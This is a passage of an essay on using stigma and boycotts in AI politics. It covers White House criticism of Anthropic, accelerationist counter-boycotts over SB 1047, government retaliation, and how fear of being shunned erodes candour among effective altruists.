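Officials have used partisan suspicion against safety advocates inside the industry too. In October 2025 David Sacks, who then led White House AI policy, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulation that would favour his company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei were sincere. Outsiders who want to slow AI and who stigmatise Anthropic by calling its talk of safety a sales pitch make Sacks's accusation easier to believe.

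Miller defends fitting the argument to the audience, and on that view several partisan campaigns could together build a bipartisan majority. This can work when both sides share a demand, such as audits of frontier models. Hunter Glenn, one of the organisers of the September march, took the safer course of telling reporters that AI safety should be a bipartisan issue. But a boycott needs people who are angry enough to act, and in February 2026 anger at Trump moved far more people to act than fear of superintelligence had.

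### Counter-boycotts

People who want faster AI development can also shun companies. In 2024 Anthropic gave lukewarm support to an amended version of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required precautions against catastrophe from the largest models. Accelerationists, who think society should develop AI as fast as possible, were furious, and some proposed punishing the company. *E/acc Cancel Culture?* supports boycotting Anthropic as a whole, along with the bill's sponsor, the safety advocate Dan Hendrycks and funders such as Open Philanthropy. It also endorses a warning from Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, that business customers were watching how much a company's policy staff favoured slowing AI down.

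The essay is much more hesitant to blame Anthropic's employees, because they disagree among themselves, many are right to put their work ahead of public politics, and movements that reward persecution tend to punish people who did nothing wrong. This is nearly the position of people on the other side who would condemn the companies but spare the staff, even though the essay condemns what Anthropic did for opposite reasons.

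The harshest penalty so far came from the government, when federal agencies stopped working with Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms. A company has little reason to show restraint if it expects the government to retaliate for it and safety campaigners to condemn the company whatever it does.

Miller's supporters could point out that the counter-boycott of 2024 did Anthropic no visible harm, and that the government's pressure in 2026 won it a surge of new users. But those users came because the public treated Anthropic as better than OpenAI. If campaigners made every frontier company equally shameful, a company under similar pressure would no longer gain new users to make up for it.

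### Candour among effective altruists

Within effective altruism, the most likely harm from stigma is that people stop being honest with each other. Someone who expects her friends to shun her for taking a job at OpenAI has a reason to keep her application secret until she has accepted. Her friends then can't talk her out of it or persuade her to set conditions for leaving. When Carlsmith published his doubts about joining Anthropic, the response included the word "sellout". The next person with similar doubts may take the job without sharing them.

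Even committed supporters find the social side difficult. One of them, who had taken his mother to protests outside the companies, asked Miller for more practical advice on how to behave around friends who build what he considers doomsday devices. He wanted to hold a firm moral line without destroying the friendships.

Advocates of stigma reply that pressure from the other side already makes people less candid. Elmore says hopes of jobs and loyalty to friends at Anthropic keep effective altruists quiet, and another advocate of slowing AI complained that the community treats people who argue for it as fringe. Both pressures can affect the same person, such as a student at an EA conference who hides her doubts about Anthropic from its recruiters and her interview with them from her friends.
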